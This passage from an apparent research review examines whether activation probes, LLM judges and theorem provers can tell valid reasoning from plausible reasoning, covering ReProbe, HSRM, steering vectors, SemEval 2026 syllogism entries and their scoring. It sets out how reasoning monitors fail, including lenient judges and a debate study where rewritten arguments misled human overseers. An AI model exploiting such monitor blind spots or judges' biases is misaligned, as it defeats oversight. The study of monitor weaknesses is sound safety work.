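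Their proof assumes that the verifier learns to judge whether each step is correct given the ones before it. If the verifier judges plausibility instead, retrying can make the reasoning worse. Suppose the correct next step leads to a surprising truth, which the model reaches in 90 per cent of attempts, and in the other 10 per cent it makes an invalid step to something plausible. Suppose also that the check passes 10 per cent of surprising statements and 95 per cent of plausible ones. Each attempt then has a 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 chance of producing a valid step that passes, and a 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 chance of producing an invalid step that passes. If the model retries until a step passes, that step will be invalid 51 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent without the check.

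### Three things a probe of reasoning might predict

Researchers have trained probes on reasoning instead of single facts. The training labels can record whether each step is valid, whether the final answer is correct, or how likely the model is to reach a correct answer from a given step, and these labels often conflict.

| What happens | Is the step valid? | Is the final answer correct? | Chance of a correct answer from here |
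|---|---|---|---|
| The model crosses out the 6s in 16/64 and answers 1/4 | No | Yes | High |
| The model makes a slip, then notices and corrects it | No | Yes | High |
| The model takes a valid step into a dead end and never gets out | Yes | No | Low |
| The model takes a valid step and makes a slip much later | Yes | No | High |

In *ReProbe*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had models solve about 10,800 mathematics problems three times each, and a language model judged whether each step was correct. They then trained a probe with fewer than 10 million parameters to predict these judgments from the activations of the model that had solved the problem. The main alternative is a process reward model, a separate language model that reads the text and scores each step. The largest ones in the comparison had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

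Ni and colleagues used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well each method found incorrect steps. This score is high when a method can catch most errors and most of the steps it flags are actually incorrect. On steps written by Qwen3-8B, the best version of the probe averaged 0.604 across eight test sets, compared with 0.565 for the best process reward model and 0.278 for random guessing. The probe's advantage came from planning and general knowledge questions, which it had not seen in training. The best process reward model did slightly better on mathematics.

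Choosing between several answers is a more practical test. Qwen3-8B answered 59.8 per cent of questions correctly in a single attempt. With 5 or 10 attempts per question, it produced at least one correct answer to 72.1 per cent of them, which is the upper limit for any method of choosing. Choosing with the best probe gave 62.8 per cent, and choosing with the best process reward model gave 61.5 per cent. The gains were larger when the probe chose between possible next steps while the model was still working. On seven of the test sets, the probe averaged 76.6 per cent this way and the best process reward model averaged 71.6 per cent.

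These results show that activations contain useful information about errors, but not that the probe detects validity. The judge that supplied the labels had access to the correct final answer, so it may have been more likely to accept steps that led to that answer. Ni and colleagues compared the judge with human annotators and found that it was about 95 per cent accurate on one mathematics dataset and about 90 per cent elsewhere. They did not report its accuracy on invalid steps with true conclusions, where this bias would matter.

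Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, trained a probe to score solutions with correct answers above solutions with incorrect ones. The training labels came only from the final answers. The probe reads the activation at the end of each step and gives the whole solution one score. With about 2 million parameters, it matched or beat a 55-million-parameter text-based verifier in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set. A 7-billion-parameter process reward model was still better on the harder mathematics tests.

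This training counts a solution as a success even if it gets from 16/64 to the correct answer, 1/4, by crossing out the 6s, so the probe isn't trained to score that solution lower. The probe can still be a good way to choose answers, because correct reasoning leads to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does.

Li and Zhu also tested models that think at length before writing a solution. The probe worked better when applied only to the final solution. For Qwen3-4B, its AUROC for ranking solutions to the same problem was 0.884 on the final solution alone and 0.672 when the thinking was included. Li and Zhu suggest that, while thinking, a model may temporarily represent a wrong hypothesis or an error that it later corrects. If so, activations are hardest to interpret during the exploratory reasoning that a monitor would most need to check.

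### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, asked whether a probe can identify why an answer is wrong and where the reasoning failed. They collected 144,000 solutions to hard mathematics problems from each of two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut off each incorrect solution at many points and had the model continue from each point 8 or 16 times. They used the share of continuations that reached the correct answer to judge whether the model could still recover.

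This method separates three kinds of failure. In some solutions, the model had almost no chance of answering correctly from the start. In others, it could still have reached the right answer from every point tested, but gave a wrong one. In the rest, it could have reached the right answer until one particular step, after which almost no continuation succeeded.

A probe trained to predict whether the final answer was correct had an AUROC of 0.81 for the larger model. A classifier using only 11 simple features of the text, such as the number of sentences and how often the model checked its work or backtracked, scored 0.77. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that a probe must lead by at least 0.05 to count as using information from the activations, and this one did not meet that threshold. Adding the probe's score to the text features still improved their AUROC by about 0.04, so the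 probe did contain some extra information.

The probe also missed 81 per cent of the solutions with a single fatal step, giving their wrong answers at least a 50 per cent chance of being correct. It missed 47 per cent of the solutions in which the model could still have recovered at every point. A stricter cutoff would catch more errors but reject more correct answers. The probe was overconfident most often when one step had ruined the solution, perhaps because the model followed that step with reasoning that looked orderly, though the study did not test this explanation.

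A second probe was trained on the same activations, but with the success rates of the continuations as labels. It ranked the two kinds of failure in the opposite order, giving lower scores to solutions with a fatal step. A probe's apparent findings about a model's reasoning can therefore depend on how the probe was trained. The two probes also differed in other ways, so the labels may not explain the whole reversal.

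Subhnil and colleagues compared how well probes and a rule based only on length could locate the fatal step. Fatal steps typically come about 70 to 75 per cent of the way through a solution, so the rule always picks a step at a fixed fraction of its length. In the smaller model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step 46.9 per cent of the time. A probe trained specifically to find that step managed 46.3 per cent on average and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several probes slightly beat the rule in one of two versions of the training. In the larger model, they tested only one probe, which also did worse than the rule.

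The activations may still contain the answer. The researchers estimated where the fatal step was from a few continuations, so some of their labels are probably wrong. For about half the solutions, the activation they stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

A fatal step can be valid but still lead the model into reasoning it can't recover from. A continuation also counts as successful even if it reaches the right answer by an invalid argument. The study is strong evidence that a probe trained on final answers is a poor guide to where reasoning fails, but it does not measure how well any probe detects invalid steps.

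### Language models as judges of reasoning

The alternative to reading activations is to have a language model judge the reasoning. Judges might also have belief bias, but showing this requires a four-cell design that crosses validity with plausibility, like the one Bertolazzi and colleagues used with syllogisms. Studies of judges in more realistic settings have found errors that resemble belief bias, but none of those described below tests judgments of validity while varying the plausibility of the conclusions.

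In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that check a mathematical solution by writing a paragraph about each step. These models tend to be too lenient. On a set of competition problems, Qwen3-8B approved 94 per cent of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 13 per cent of the flawed ones. When it missed an error, its paragraph often just repeated the faulty calculation and called it correct.

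This suggested that the verdict was already set before the model wrote the paragraph. To test this, Zhou and colleagues looked at the activation at the paragraph break just before each verdict. They subtracted the average activation before wrongly accepted steps from the average before correctly rejected ones, and steered the model with the difference. At the best setting, this cut missed errors by a third. A similar vector for leniency cut rejections of correct solutions by 57 per cent.

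Steering the model in the same direction for every solution reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, much as a shift in criterion would. A better method first used a probe to estimate whether the whole solution was correct, then made the model stricter with solutions that seemed wrong and more lenient with those that seemed right. For a 20-billion-parameter model already trained to check solutions, this raised a combined score for both kinds of accuracy from 41.5 to 51.1.

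The method uses an opinion of the whole solution to decide how strictly to judge its steps, which is close to what belief bias does in people. This improved the results here because solutions that look wrong usually are wrong. But the method should miss more errors in flawed solutions that look right, because it makes the model more lenient toward them. Zhou and colleagues did not vary the plausibility of the conclusions, so they measured leniency rather than belief bias.

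*LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which language models acting as judges supplied a missing premise. One step in a solution derived that something was "controlled" from the facts that it was "operational" and had "dispensers". The problem contained a rule linking these facts to the conclusion, but the solution did not cite it. A program that checks logical proofs rejected the step, while the judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues conclude that judges put plausibility ahead of logic.

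The example is weaker evidence than that, because the rule was part of the problem. The conclusion did follow from everything the judges had read, and they may have simply looked the rule up. A clearer test would remove the rule from the problem. Wu and colleagues also describe the opposite mistake, in which a judge rejected a valid step that combined several inferences. The step was, in effect, that one of two things must be true and either would mean there was no infection, so there was no infection.

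Wu and colleagues also compared the judges with human experts on a larger sample. Three language models agreed with the experts on 77 to 87 per cent of steps, even with a reference solution. The best combination of a language model and the proof-checking program agreed on 98.8 per cent without a reference solution. The judges therefore make many mistakes, but we can't tell how many come from belief bias without plausibility ratings.

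The best comparison with human belief bias comes from Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a possible answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7 per cent when the same answers came with a plausible explanation, and 28.6 per cent when the answers came with a supporting chain of thought.

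The models also rejected fewer correct answers, so Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out why. The models' criterion for accepting an answer became more lenient by about 0.4 standard deviations, while their sensitivity showed no clear change. Dube and colleagues drew the same conclusion about belief bias in people. The content of the explanation mattered, since generic text made the models slightly stricter and explanations written for a different question made them much stricter. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna did not become more likely to accept wrong answers.

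However, a plausible argument made models in this study accept a false conclusion, whereas belief bias makes people accept a bad argument because its conclusion is plausible. The models also judged whether an answer matched an image, not whether it followed from premises. Both effects would be a problem for a judge that reads a chain of thought together with its answer, because the reasoning and the answer could each make the other seem more convincing.

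People can be misled in similar ways when they judge arguments written by AI. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read debates in which two language models accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, such as a preference for longer answers or technical language. Overall, this moved 8.6 per cent of verdicts towards the rewritten side (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

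One of the four kinds of rewriting added logical fallacies, such as attacking a distorted version of the opponent's argument, to test whether people would overlook the bad reasoning. The estimated shift was 7.1 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the fallacies may have had no effect. The researchers also kept only rewritten debates that changed at least one language model's verdict, which makes the debates more persuasive than a typical sample. People chose a culprit without saying whether each argument was valid, so even a clear effect would not have been evidence of belief bias.

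### When belief is good evidence

Defenders of truth signals can reply that most monitoring isn't about validity. If a model tells a user something false while its activations mark the statement as false, it doesn't matter how the model reasoned. Truth signals can also find false premises that a validity check would miss, such as "all mammals walk" in the argument about whales.

A second reply is that belief is often reasonable evidence about an argument that nobody can check perfectly. Suppose the premises are known to be true, and a careful reader finds no mistake in 95 per cent of valid arguments and 20 per cent of invalid ones. The reader examines an argument that had a 50 per cent chance of being valid and finds nothing wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is valid rises to

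(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.83.

Now suppose the conclusion contradicts a well-tested result, so that the argument had only a 5 per cent chance of being valid. After an equally careful reading, the chance is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.20.

The reader should believe the first argument and doubt the second, even though they looked equally good. In belief bias experiments, by contrast, the arguments are short enough to check completely.

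The more reliable a check is, the less prior belief should count. If a computer program accepts every valid proof and only one in a million invalid ones, a proof that passes is almost certainly valid, even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of being valid beforehand. Doubting a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was therefore reasonable only until a computer had verified it.

This defence works best when a monitor combines plausibility with an independent check of the logic. It works less well when the monitor relies only on plausibility and a person reviews its flags. The person will usually find the same conclusions implausible, and may mistake the flag for a second reason to doubt them. The monitor will also miss many of the errors that people miss, since both tend to accept invalid arguments with plausible conclusions.

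## Ways to separate validity from plausibility

A monitor that tracks plausibility needs a separate test for validity. Researchers have looked for one by altering a model's activations, training models on material where plausibility doesn't help, and translating arguments into a formal language that a program can check. Most of this work aims to correct a model's answers, so it doesn't establish whether these methods would help a monitor.

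### The task-difference vector

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried to reduce belief bias with a vector that separates their two tasks. They averaged the activations over every item in the validity task, did the same for the plausibility task, and subtracted:

d = mean activation in the validity task − mean activation in the plausibility task.

Each average includes both "yes" and "no" items, so d, unlike the validity and plausibility vectors, doesn't point from one answer to the other. The researchers added 1.5 × d at one layer while the model judged syllogisms without a chain of thought.

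| Model | Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | CE before | CE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

Because the accuracy figures weight the four cells equally, combining them with CE shows where the change came from. In Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy rose from 64 to 79 per cent where validity and plausibility conflict, but fell from 99 to 86 per cent where they agree. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but far fewer of them followed plausibility. Chain of thought, by contrast, removed most of the mistakes. The much better result for Qwen3-14B, 96.7 per cent, may be a copying error, because one of the paper's tables gives the same accuracy for that model with chain of thought.

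The vector did more than make Qwen2.5-32B more or less likely to answer "valid" overall. Under the bell curves fitted earlier to the model's direct answers, shifting the criterion equally for all arguments lowers CE to 0.07 only if the model gives nearly the same answer every time, which would put accuracy at about 54 per cent. The layers after the intervention must therefore have treated plausible and implausible arguments differently.

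Bertolazzi and colleagues take this success as further evidence that entangled representations cause belief bias. But the two tasks also differ in their instructions, their answer words and the presence of premises, so the vector may just mark the prompt more clearly as a question about validity. Subtracting the average for an unrelated task, such as judging whether requests are harmful, would test this. The researchers also tried five scales and every layer, and do not describe a separate set of syllogisms for choosing among them, so the best results may be partly due to chance.

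### Steering towards correct answers

Valentino and colleagues built their vector from a model's successes and failures. From their large set of syllogisms, which covers 24 logical forms, they used 2,400 to calculate the vector and another 2,400 to test it. The vector is the average activation before correct answers minus the average before wrong ones:

Δ = mean activation before correct answers − mean activation before wrong answers

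steered activation = original activation + αΔ.

The number α sets the strength and direction of the steering. In Llama 3.2 1B, the best α raised accuracy from 58 to 74 per cent, but it was negative, which means the model improved when the researchers pushed it towards the activations that came before wrong answers. The same was true in 5 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt.

Δ seems to mostly affect how readily a model answers "valid". Negative values of α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments, and positive values raised it on invalid ones. Valentino and colleagues' measure of content effects includes the gap in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments, so narrowing that gap improves the score even if plausibility affects the model's answers as much as before.

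For two models, no fixed α helped. The researchers therefore chose the direction separately for each argument, with a method they call K-CAST:

1. Store the activations for the training arguments, each labelled with its true validity.
2. Find the stored activations most similar to that of the new argument.
3. Take a majority vote of their labels, written ŷ, which is +1 for valid and −1 for invalid.
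4. Replace the activation with the original activation − ŷαΔ.

This pushes the model towards "valid" when the neighbours are mostly valid and towards "invalid" otherwise. Accuracy rose from 77.8 to 92.6 per cent in Llama 3.2 3B but stayed at 85.3 per cent in Qwen2.5 3B.

### Do the activations contain validity information that the answer ignores?

The gain in Llama 3.2 3B suggests that they do. Valentino and colleagues do not report how often the vote is right, but their results set a lower limit. Without steering, the model misjudged 22.2 per cent of the arguments. Steering raised accuracy by 14.8 percentage points, so it must have corrected at least two-thirds of these errors. If steering only moves answers towards the vote, the vote was right in all the cases that steering corrected.

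This fits the suggestion by Kim and colleagues that world knowledge can suppress a model's learned reasoning mechanism. But the activations might contain an argument's form without containing whether it is valid. The stored and new arguments come from the same 24 forms, written in standard phrases such as "all A are B". An argument's nearest neighbours may be those with the same pattern of "all", "some" and "no", in which case their stored labels provide the answer. A program that matched these words could do the same. Researchers could test whether the model itself works out validity by leaving some forms out of the stored set and trying the vote on them.

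Steering had modest side effects in two of the three models Valentino and colleagues checked. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 2 to 4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 7B, but by 9 to 12 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. On a different test of deduction, steering raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points in Llama and Qwen and lowered it by 10 points in Gemma.

### Replacing content with letters inside the model

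A more elaborate method tries to give the model the activations it would have had if the argument's terms were letters. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* pairs syllogisms such as "All flowers need water…" with abstract versions such as "All X need Y…". For each of several middle layers, a small neural network called an Abstractor learns to predict the abstract version's activation from the original's.

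At test time, the model reads the argument once so that the Abstractor can make its prediction, â. It then reads the argument again while the program blends the prediction into the activation a of each token:

steered activation = (1 − α)a + αâ.

The strength α rises steadily from the start of the syllogism to its end. The paper's measure of success is accuracy × (1 − gap), where the gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments whose validity and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. The table gives averages for six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on a scale of 0 to 100.

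| | English | Six widely used languages | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.1 | 47.8 | 52.0 |
| Abstractors | 97.0 | 85.6 | 68.4 |

A model that always answers "valid" scores 50 on this scale, since half of its answers are right and its gap is zero. The starting score of 52 in the last column may therefore mean that models were barely judging the arguments.

In English, the method must do more than remove content, because with Abstractors the models' accuracy was 4 to 17 per cent higher on real syllogisms than on the versions with letters. This could happen because each Abstractor learns to imitate an abstract argument that the model judged correctly and that has the same validity as the real one, and to avoid arguments of the opposite validity. It therefore learns from labels to classify arguments by validity, then gives the model an activation that leads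 to the right answer.

The Abstractors transferred to other languages even though they were trained only on English. A network that relied on the English words "all" and "no" should fail in Chinese or Russian. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?* that steering built from English syllogisms raised accuracy in other languages by up to 36 per cent. The models must represent some property of these arguments in a similar way across languages, although that property could be the arguments' form rather than their validity.

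Abstractors also lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge, more in factual subjects such as geography than in reasoning subjects such as formal logic, as one would expect from a method that suppresses content. An operator would have to switch them on only for questions about validity.

### Training where plausibility is no help

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples of a task. In 2024, Bertolazzi, Gatt and Bernardi fine-tuned models on syllogisms made of invented words. Nobody has beliefs about invented words, so the model can reduce its errors only by using the form of the argument. But this training doesn't penalise a model for relying on plausibility when the words are real. To do that, the training set needs real-word examples in which half of the plausible conclusions and half of the implausible ones are valid, so that a model that follows plausibility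 gets half of them wrong.

Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026), in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, combined the two approaches. They started with 960 English syllogisms and used a program to produce about 23,500, some with real nouns and some with symbols or gibberish, balanced across the four cells. They then trained mDeBERTa, a small model that classifies text instead of writing it, and it judged every argument in the English test correctly. They also designed penalties for uneven performance across the cells, but ordinary training on the enlarged data worked just as well.

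In a test with 12 languages, a model with ordinary training scored 91 per cent, and one trained with a penalty for bias and some additional data scored 100. The evidence is thin for Shaikh and colleagues' claim that the symbols and gibberish also helped. Adding them corrected two of the 192 test items in one comparison and caused one more error in another.

Fine-tuning also works on larger models. In the Abstractor study, it scored 98.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 98.8 for Gemma-2-9B, slightly above the Abstractors, but only 88.1 for Mistral-7B, where the Abstractors scored 96.1. Fine-tuning does not always work well, however. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) trained small language models on a mixture of ordinary sentences and logical notation. Its best model scored 27.8 in the same competition that Shaikh and colleagues entered.

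### The SemEval competition

That competition, held at SemEval in 2026, gave entrants 960 labelled English syllogisms in varied wording. One of them argues that not all canines are fish and no fish are mammals, so every canine is a mammal. It is invalid but has a plausible conclusion. Two of the four subtasks ask only whether an argument is valid, and the other two also ask which premises the conclusion needs. The published leaderboards in Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show these leading scores out of 100:

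| Subtask | Leading scores |
|---|---|
| English | 100, shared by at least nine teams |
| English, with irrelevant premises | 100, shared by two teams |
| Twelve languages | 100, shared by three teams |
| Twelve languages, with irrelevant premises | 97.2, with the next team at 49.5 |

Many entries split the work between a language model and a simple program. In Muhamad and colleagues' system, Gemini 3 Flash rewrites an argument in standard sentences and replaces its terms with letters. A program then identifies the argument's form and looks it up in a list of the 24 valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) also used a lookup, and both teams scored 100 on the English subtask. Shaikh and colleagues also scored 100 without such a program, so the competition doesn't show that formal methods are necessary for arguments this simple.

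A perfect score also required agreeing with some doubtful labels. One argument runs "No bikes are cars; every bike is a vehicle; therefore some vehicles are bikes." The dataset labels it invalid, and Muhamad and colleagues present a language model's answer of "valid" as an example of plausibility bias. But the argument is valid, because the conclusion follows from the second premise alone if bikes exist, which the competition assumes. It isn't a proper syllogism, since no third term links bikes to vehicles.

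Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, found more cases like this. Their system made 21 errors on 500 of the training syllogisms. They attribute 10 to wrong labels, 9 to differences between Aristotle's logic and modern logic, and only 2 to clear mistakes by the system. The organisers seem to have corrected the plainly wrong labels in the test set, but the differences between the two logics remained.

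### An unstable ranking

For the two subtasks that ask only about validity, the competition ranks entries by

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + total content effect)),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The total content effect uses absolute differences in accuracy, so random errors can raise it but never make it negative. The English test has only 191 arguments, about 48 per cell. One mistake lowers accuracy in its cell by about 2 points, which gives a content effect of about 1 and cuts the score from 100 to about 58.

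On the leaderboard, a team with one wrong answer scored 57.7, while a team with four wrong answers scored 95.8. The second team's content effect was only 0.02, so its four errors must have fallen almost evenly across the cells. With so few errors, that even spread could easily be chance.

Kartáč and colleagues worked out what to expect from a system with no bias at all. If its true accuracy is a in every cell and each cell has N arguments, then the expected content effect, in percentage points, is about

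200 × √(a(1 − a) / (πN)).

For a system that is 98 per cent accurate, with 48 arguments per cell, this gives 2.3, and the score falls below 45. In simulations by Kartáč and colleagues, only four of the entries in the English subtask had a content effect larger than chance would readily produce. The others may still be biased, because a test this small can't detect a modest effect. Kartáč and colleagues had a reason to dislike the ranking, since they came 19th of 35, but the arithmetic supports their criticism.

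### Checking one argument by proof

Kartáč and colleagues used an automated theorem prover, a program that searches for a proof. Such a program can find a proof for the argument about whales because the argument is valid, even though its conclusion is implausible.

1. **Original argument.** All mammals walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales walk.
2. **Letters for terms.** With A for mammals, B for things that walk and C for whales, this becomes "all A are B; all C are A; therefore all C are B."
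3. **Translation into logic.** The premises become ∀x(A(x) → B(x)) and ∀x(C(x) → A(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if … then". The conclusion becomes ∀x(C(x) → B(x)).
4. **Search for a counterexample.** The prover supposes that the premises are true and the conclusion false. There must then be something, say k, that is a C but not a B. Since every C is an A, k is an A, and since every A is a B, k is a B. This is a contradiction, so no counterexample exists and the argument is valid.

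The same procedure shows that the argument about roses is invalid. With A for flowers, B for things that need water and C for roses, its form is "all A are B; all C are B; therefore all C are A". Here k is a C but not an A, so it must also be a B, which contradicts nothing. A situation with one flower and one rose that isn't a flower, both needing water, makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

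The prover never uses the meanings of A, B and C, so plausibility cannot affect this step. The logic must still include any assumptions the argument relies on, such as that every term has at least one member. Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, also check that the premises can be true together, because any conclusion follows from contradictory premises.

Kartáč and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model on the 500 training syllogisms. It was 84 per cent accurate when it judged the arguments directly and 96 per cent accurate when it translated them into formulas for a prover to check. When it translated the arguments and then judged the formulas itself, it was 79 per cent accurate, so the improvement came from the prover and not from the notation.

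### Bias in the translation

A language model usually translates the argument for the prover, and plausibility could influence the translation. For example, the model might turn the false premise "all mammals walk" into the true one "some mammals walk". The prover would then correctly report that the translated argument is invalid, even though the original is valid.

Akinfaderin and Diallo's results help to show whether this happens. They combined the votes of five language-model classifiers and used the Z3 solver to decide 3-to-2 votes. They report accuracy in each cell, so CE can be calculated. The last column gives the content effect as the competition measures it, in percentage points.

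| | Valid, plausible | Valid, implausible | Invalid, plausible | Invalid, implausible | CE | Competition's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classifiers | 95.9% | 96.0% | 90.2% | 91.9% | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| Classifiers, with Z3 for close votes | 95.6% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 93.5% | 0.004 | 2.9 |
| Z3 alone | 50.5% | 53.9% | 98.0% | 97.2% | −0.021 | 26.3 |

Z3 alone has a CE close to zero, so its mistakes had little to do with plausibility, even though it looks extremely biased by the competition's measure. The mistakes came from translation errors and were nearly always on valid arguments, because changing one premise usually makes a valid argument invalid but rarely makes an invalid one valid.

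The classifiers' CE of 0.008 leaves almost no content bias for Z3 to correct, although Akinfaderin and Diallo suggest that close votes reveal such bias and that Z3 corrects it. Z3 overruled the majority in 30 cases, correctly in 19 and wrongly in 11. In all 11 errors, it rejected a valid argument after a faulty translation, and 8 of these arguments had implausible content. If plausible and implausible arguments were equally likely to be wrongly rejected, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of 8 or more being implausible, so this is only weak evidence of bias in the translation.

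Some translation errors come from the language itself. Muhamad and colleagues found a French argument in which "dog" and "canine" had both become "chien". "Every dog is a canine" then meant only "every dog is a dog", and the argument had only two terms left, so their program rejected it even though it was valid. Their best multilingual system avoids some of these problems by first translating only the logical words into English and leaving the terms in the original language.

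Translation is also much easier for syllogisms than for ordinary reasoning, because syllogisms use only four kinds of sentence. The individual steps of a proof written in Lean need no translation because they are already in a formal language, but people still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the claim they care about.

### What a monitor could use

The task-difference vector doesn't give a monitor a signal that distinguishes good arguments from bad ones, because it is the same for every argument. When researchers add the vector at a layer, it shifts all of a linear probe's scores at that layer by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. It could change scores in later layers less predictably, so anyone who steers a model should retest its existing monitors.

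K-CAST's vote is more useful, because a monitor could read it without steering the model and flag any argument where the vote disagrees with the model's answer. In Llama 3.2 3B, this would have caught at least two-thirds of the errors, if the assumption behind that estimate holds. The number of false alarms is unknown. An Abstractor's prediction or a small classifier like the one Shaikh and colleagues trained could serve the same purpose.

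A prover does not depend on the model's own judgment of the argument. Even with Akinfaderin and Diallo's poor translations, Z3 alone accepted only 2 to 3 per cent of invalid arguments. But it also rejected about half of the valid ones, so a rejected argument should get a new translation or a human check before anyone concludes that the reasoning is bad.

Developers could also train a probe directly on validity, using data in which validity and plausibility are uncorrelated. Suppose that validity adds a vector a to an argument's activation and invalidity subtracts it, while a plausible conclusion adds b and an implausible one subtracts it. The difference between the average valid and invalid activations is then

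2a + 2(q₁ − q₀)b,

where q₁ is the share of valid arguments with plausible conclusions and q₀ is the share of invalid ones. If the shares are 80 and 20 per cent, the result is 2a + 1.2b, and the probe absorbs a good deal of plausibility. If they are equal, b cancels and leaves 2a.

Balanced data may still not be enough. If a and b point in similar directions, a probe that uses a alone will still respond to b. For vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.55, the scores along a are:

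| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible conclusion** | 1.55 | −0.45 |
| **Implausible conclusion** | 0.45 | −1.55 |

The probe classifies all four cells correctly, but the two where validity and plausibility conflict lie much closer to the threshold, so noise will cause more mistakes there. Logistic regression can reduce this problem by finding a direction that is sensitive to a but not to b. The correction that Marks and Tegmark used for truth probes would also help, because with balanced data it gives less weight to the plausibility direction.

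The training data should also reuse each conclusion in valid and invalid arguments and vary the answer words, as in the experiment proposed earlier for truth probes. The test set should contain logical forms that are absent from the training data, to show whether the probe has learned more than a list of patterns. Valentino and colleagues trained validity probes on arguments from all four cells, but neither they nor the others who built these detectors tested them on steps in a chain of thought. Those steps are harder to judge because they often leave premises unstated or rely on something the model wrote much earlier.
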